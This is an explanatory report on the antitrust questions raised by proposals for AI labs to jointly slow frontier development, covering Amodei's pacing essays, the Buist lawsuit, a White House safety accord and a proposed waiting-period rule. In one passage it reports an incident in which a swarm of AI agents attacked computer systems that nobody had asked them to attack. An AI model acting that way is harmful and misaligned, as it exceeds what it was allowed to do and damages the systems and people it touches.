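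Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous has to persuade Congress. Amodei's argument is similar, because he thinks commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse. He was probably right that labs would need legal protection to agree on how fast to move.

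For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation between AI companies needed an exemption from antitrust law. Most said no, but thought guidance would help, perhaps as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said that the 1978 decision arguably prevents officials from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for greater safety. The Chamber chose the respondents itself and didn't name them, so their answers may not represent the profession.

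Companies that decide separately are much safer legally, even if they watch each other closely. If Alder announces a six-week delay and Birch decides to wait too after reading the announcement, they haven't necessarily agreed to anything. In 2007 the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who alleges only this kind of parallel behaviour can't go to trial. The plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, for example that each company did something that would have made no sense unless the others did it too.

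An offer to a competitor can still be illegal when it is made in public. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest that a rival stop competing with it on price. A lab therefore takes less legal risk by announcing that it will wait six weeks than by offering to wait if its rivals do.

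### From the employees' letter to a request for a waiver

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees made no promises for their employers, so the letter wasn't an agreement between companies. In August Siegler noted that the labs still had no formal agreement to slow down. By then Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed it.

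On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the labs to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

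His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each lab, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that it is being kept.

Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

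The first step helps with the second, since evaluators inside a lab could tell its competitors whether it was keeping its word. But the second step raises legal problems. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

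*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, and Axios later counted Hassabis among the supporters. Musk, whose lab was behind, had less to lose than Amodei. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier, Stan reported.

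President Trump answered that no regulation was needed, according to Noah's summary that week. Law360 reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging". Amodei had described a narrow waiver. A narrow waiver might let engineers from different labs compare test results, but labs would need a much broader one to agree on how fast to develop their models.

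Sacks had objected to government oversight even before the September essay. In August he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", where models would wait in line for approval as American drivers do for licences, and that China wouldn't adopt the same constraints, Fortune reported. The warning about queues is reasonable, since the government's existing testing centre is short of money. Amodei's answer on China, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to allow some caution. That answer depends on export controls on chips continuing to work.

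Hanley and Rao (2026) shared the administration's suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they called the request for an exemption a ruse, although they also proposed a way for the labs to hold safety talks.

A more modest option for Congress is a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on sharing information about threats. It has a precedent in a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they warn each other about cyberattacks. But a law that protected the sharing of warnings wouldn't by itself permit companies to agree to train models more slowly.

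### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in northern California. They pay for the companies' products, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), and live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent other subscribers too.

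The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and a court order to stop. They don't claim that the companies' safety worries are fake, and they may not need to, because the 1978 ruling against the engineers didn't depend on their worries being fake.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, rather than the secret emails or meeting minutes that antitrust plaintiffs normally look for. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as an acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that they also cite the companies' request for a waiver. They argue that the companies must have known the plan was legally risky because they asked for one, and that they showed intent by going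 ahead without an answer.

The argument about the waiver is weak. People often ask for permission because they want to obey the law, and companies would stop asking if a court treated the request as an admission of guilt. US law also protects lobbying. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though that was their aim. Amodei's appeal for government help probably has similar protection, but a private agreement with other labs wouldn't.

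Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, though it has an innocent reading. He may have meant that the labs would limit their speed without permission, or only that they would do joint work that is already legal. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the labs have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. On the day Lehane spoke, AFP reported that the same three labs were planning a standards body, so that may be what they had been working on for several weeks. A common test would not limit the labs' speed unless it took long enough to delay releases.

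The statements that Stan reports don't give a maximum speed, a starting date or a penalty. An unwritten agreement can still be illegal, but it is hard to prove that four companies accepted a limit if nobody can say what it was. The case against Musk's company looks weakest, because Lehane didn't name it as one of OpenAI's partners.

Harm is also hard to prove. Suppose the agreement had made a $20-a-month service 10% worse than it would otherwise have been, starting on the day of the essay. Each subscriber would have lost 40 cents by the time the plaintiffs filed the case, or $1.20 after tripling. Even that overstates the loss, because slowing work on a model's replacement doesn't make the current model 10% worse within a week. The request for a court order makes more sense than the claim for damages, because plaintiffs can seek an order to prevent a future loss.

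OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work that autumn, which gave the plaintiffs more evidence to cite. But each company gave its own safety or security reasons, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the delays were longer than they would have been without an agreement. In Zhang and colleagues' game, two labs that colluded released models only slightly less often than two that competed, so launch dates alone probably wouldn't show whether the labs had an agreement.

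By early December the press had reported no ruling in the case. If a judge lets it continue, the plaintiffs can demand the labs' internal schedules, but the public might not see them, because companies usually ask courts to seal commercial plans.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The customers in *Buist* were already suing four of these six companies.

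Gan describes four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) used the phrase "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

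It contains no limit on speed. Gan concluded that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that. Audits could still lower the danger if they led labs to do more safety work, and an auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to delay a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier.

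The accord also didn't resolve the antitrust problem. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. The president's support offers little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that encouragement from officials doesn't excuse an illegal agreement between competitors. Only Congress can grant an exemption. Still, labs would find it far easier to defend meetings about how to audit models than about when to finish them.

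In Gan's model, labs could also slow the race by publishing their discoveries about making AI more capable as soon as they made them. If every lab did this, no lab could get ahead, and none would have much reason to hurry. But labs would be tempted to keep their best ideas secret, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published. A lab that earns its money from having the best closed model is also unlikely to publish its discoveries voluntarily.

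### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test and audit them. Evaluators would work inside the labs. The government could block training that was too risky, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

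If Congress sets the pace, the labs don't have to agree with each other, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. Critics would still suspect the labs of self-interest, but the charge would be regulatory capture, which is what Sacks called the plan in December.

The waiting period would delay the next model by less than its length, because engineers could continue working with the older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research k times as fast and the wait is w days, the delay is:

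w × (1 − 1/k)

| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

This assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait. The rule would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a much larger effect once AI does most of it, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. A lab that exaggerated how much its models speed up research would also overstate how much the rule delays it.

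The rule applies to a lab's own use of the model, so it wouldn't stop the lab from selling the model. It might bring some launches forward, because a lab that can't yet use its best model for research has less reason to keep it from customers. But a release would also let competitors use the model, unless the rule covered them too.

The power to block training could have a larger effect on release dates, because it would stop a model months before launch. Rivals would find it harder to exploit than the power officials used against Fable 5, because outsiders can't test a model that hasn't been trained. Amazon's researchers could look for faults in Fable because it was already on sale.

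### Whether a speed limit freezes the existing order

Critics object that a limit would favor whichever lab is ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article from before the September essay, compared AI safety rules to a generic-drug approval process designed by the makers of the original drugs. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning, having made a profit for two quarters in a row and begun preparing to sell shares to the public, and he didn't think a company in that position should decide how fast everyone goes.

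Amodei's own wording lends the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant that no lab would have to fall behind for being careful, but a competitor in second place could read the phrase as a promise that it would remain second.

He had replied to the charge in August, in a post that the newsletter The Code reproduced. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Its preferred version of pacing would limit only the most advanced models, not those of companies that are catching up, so it would hurt the frontier labs' business most.

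Whether he is right depends on who has to obey the limit. Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch. The table shows each lab's progress in months of work at full speed, counted from where Birch is now.

| Who has to halve their speed | Alder after a year | Birch after a year | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Both labs | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader | 12 | 12 | 0 |

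If both labs halve their speed, the critics are right. Alder keeps its lead, and Birch needs a year instead of six months to reach Alder's current level. Alder can charge customers for the better model throughout that year. If the limit applies only to the leader, Birch catches up within a year and Amodei's reply holds.

But Birch can't then overtake, because the limit applies to it too once it reaches the frontier. Siegler compared the labs' caution in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers follow a safety car and can close the gap but not pass. Under such a limit, Alder would lose its lead, but nobody could take its place, and a large company with many customers may be comfortable with a permanent tie. The limit would also partly suit Cohere, which could catch up if it had enough money and chips but could never win by being faster.

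The order could still change if a lab could earn permission to move sooner. In September Amodei described pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A lab with better safety research would finish that work earlier and could go ahead of the others. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would not reward that lab, because careful and careless labs would wait equally long.
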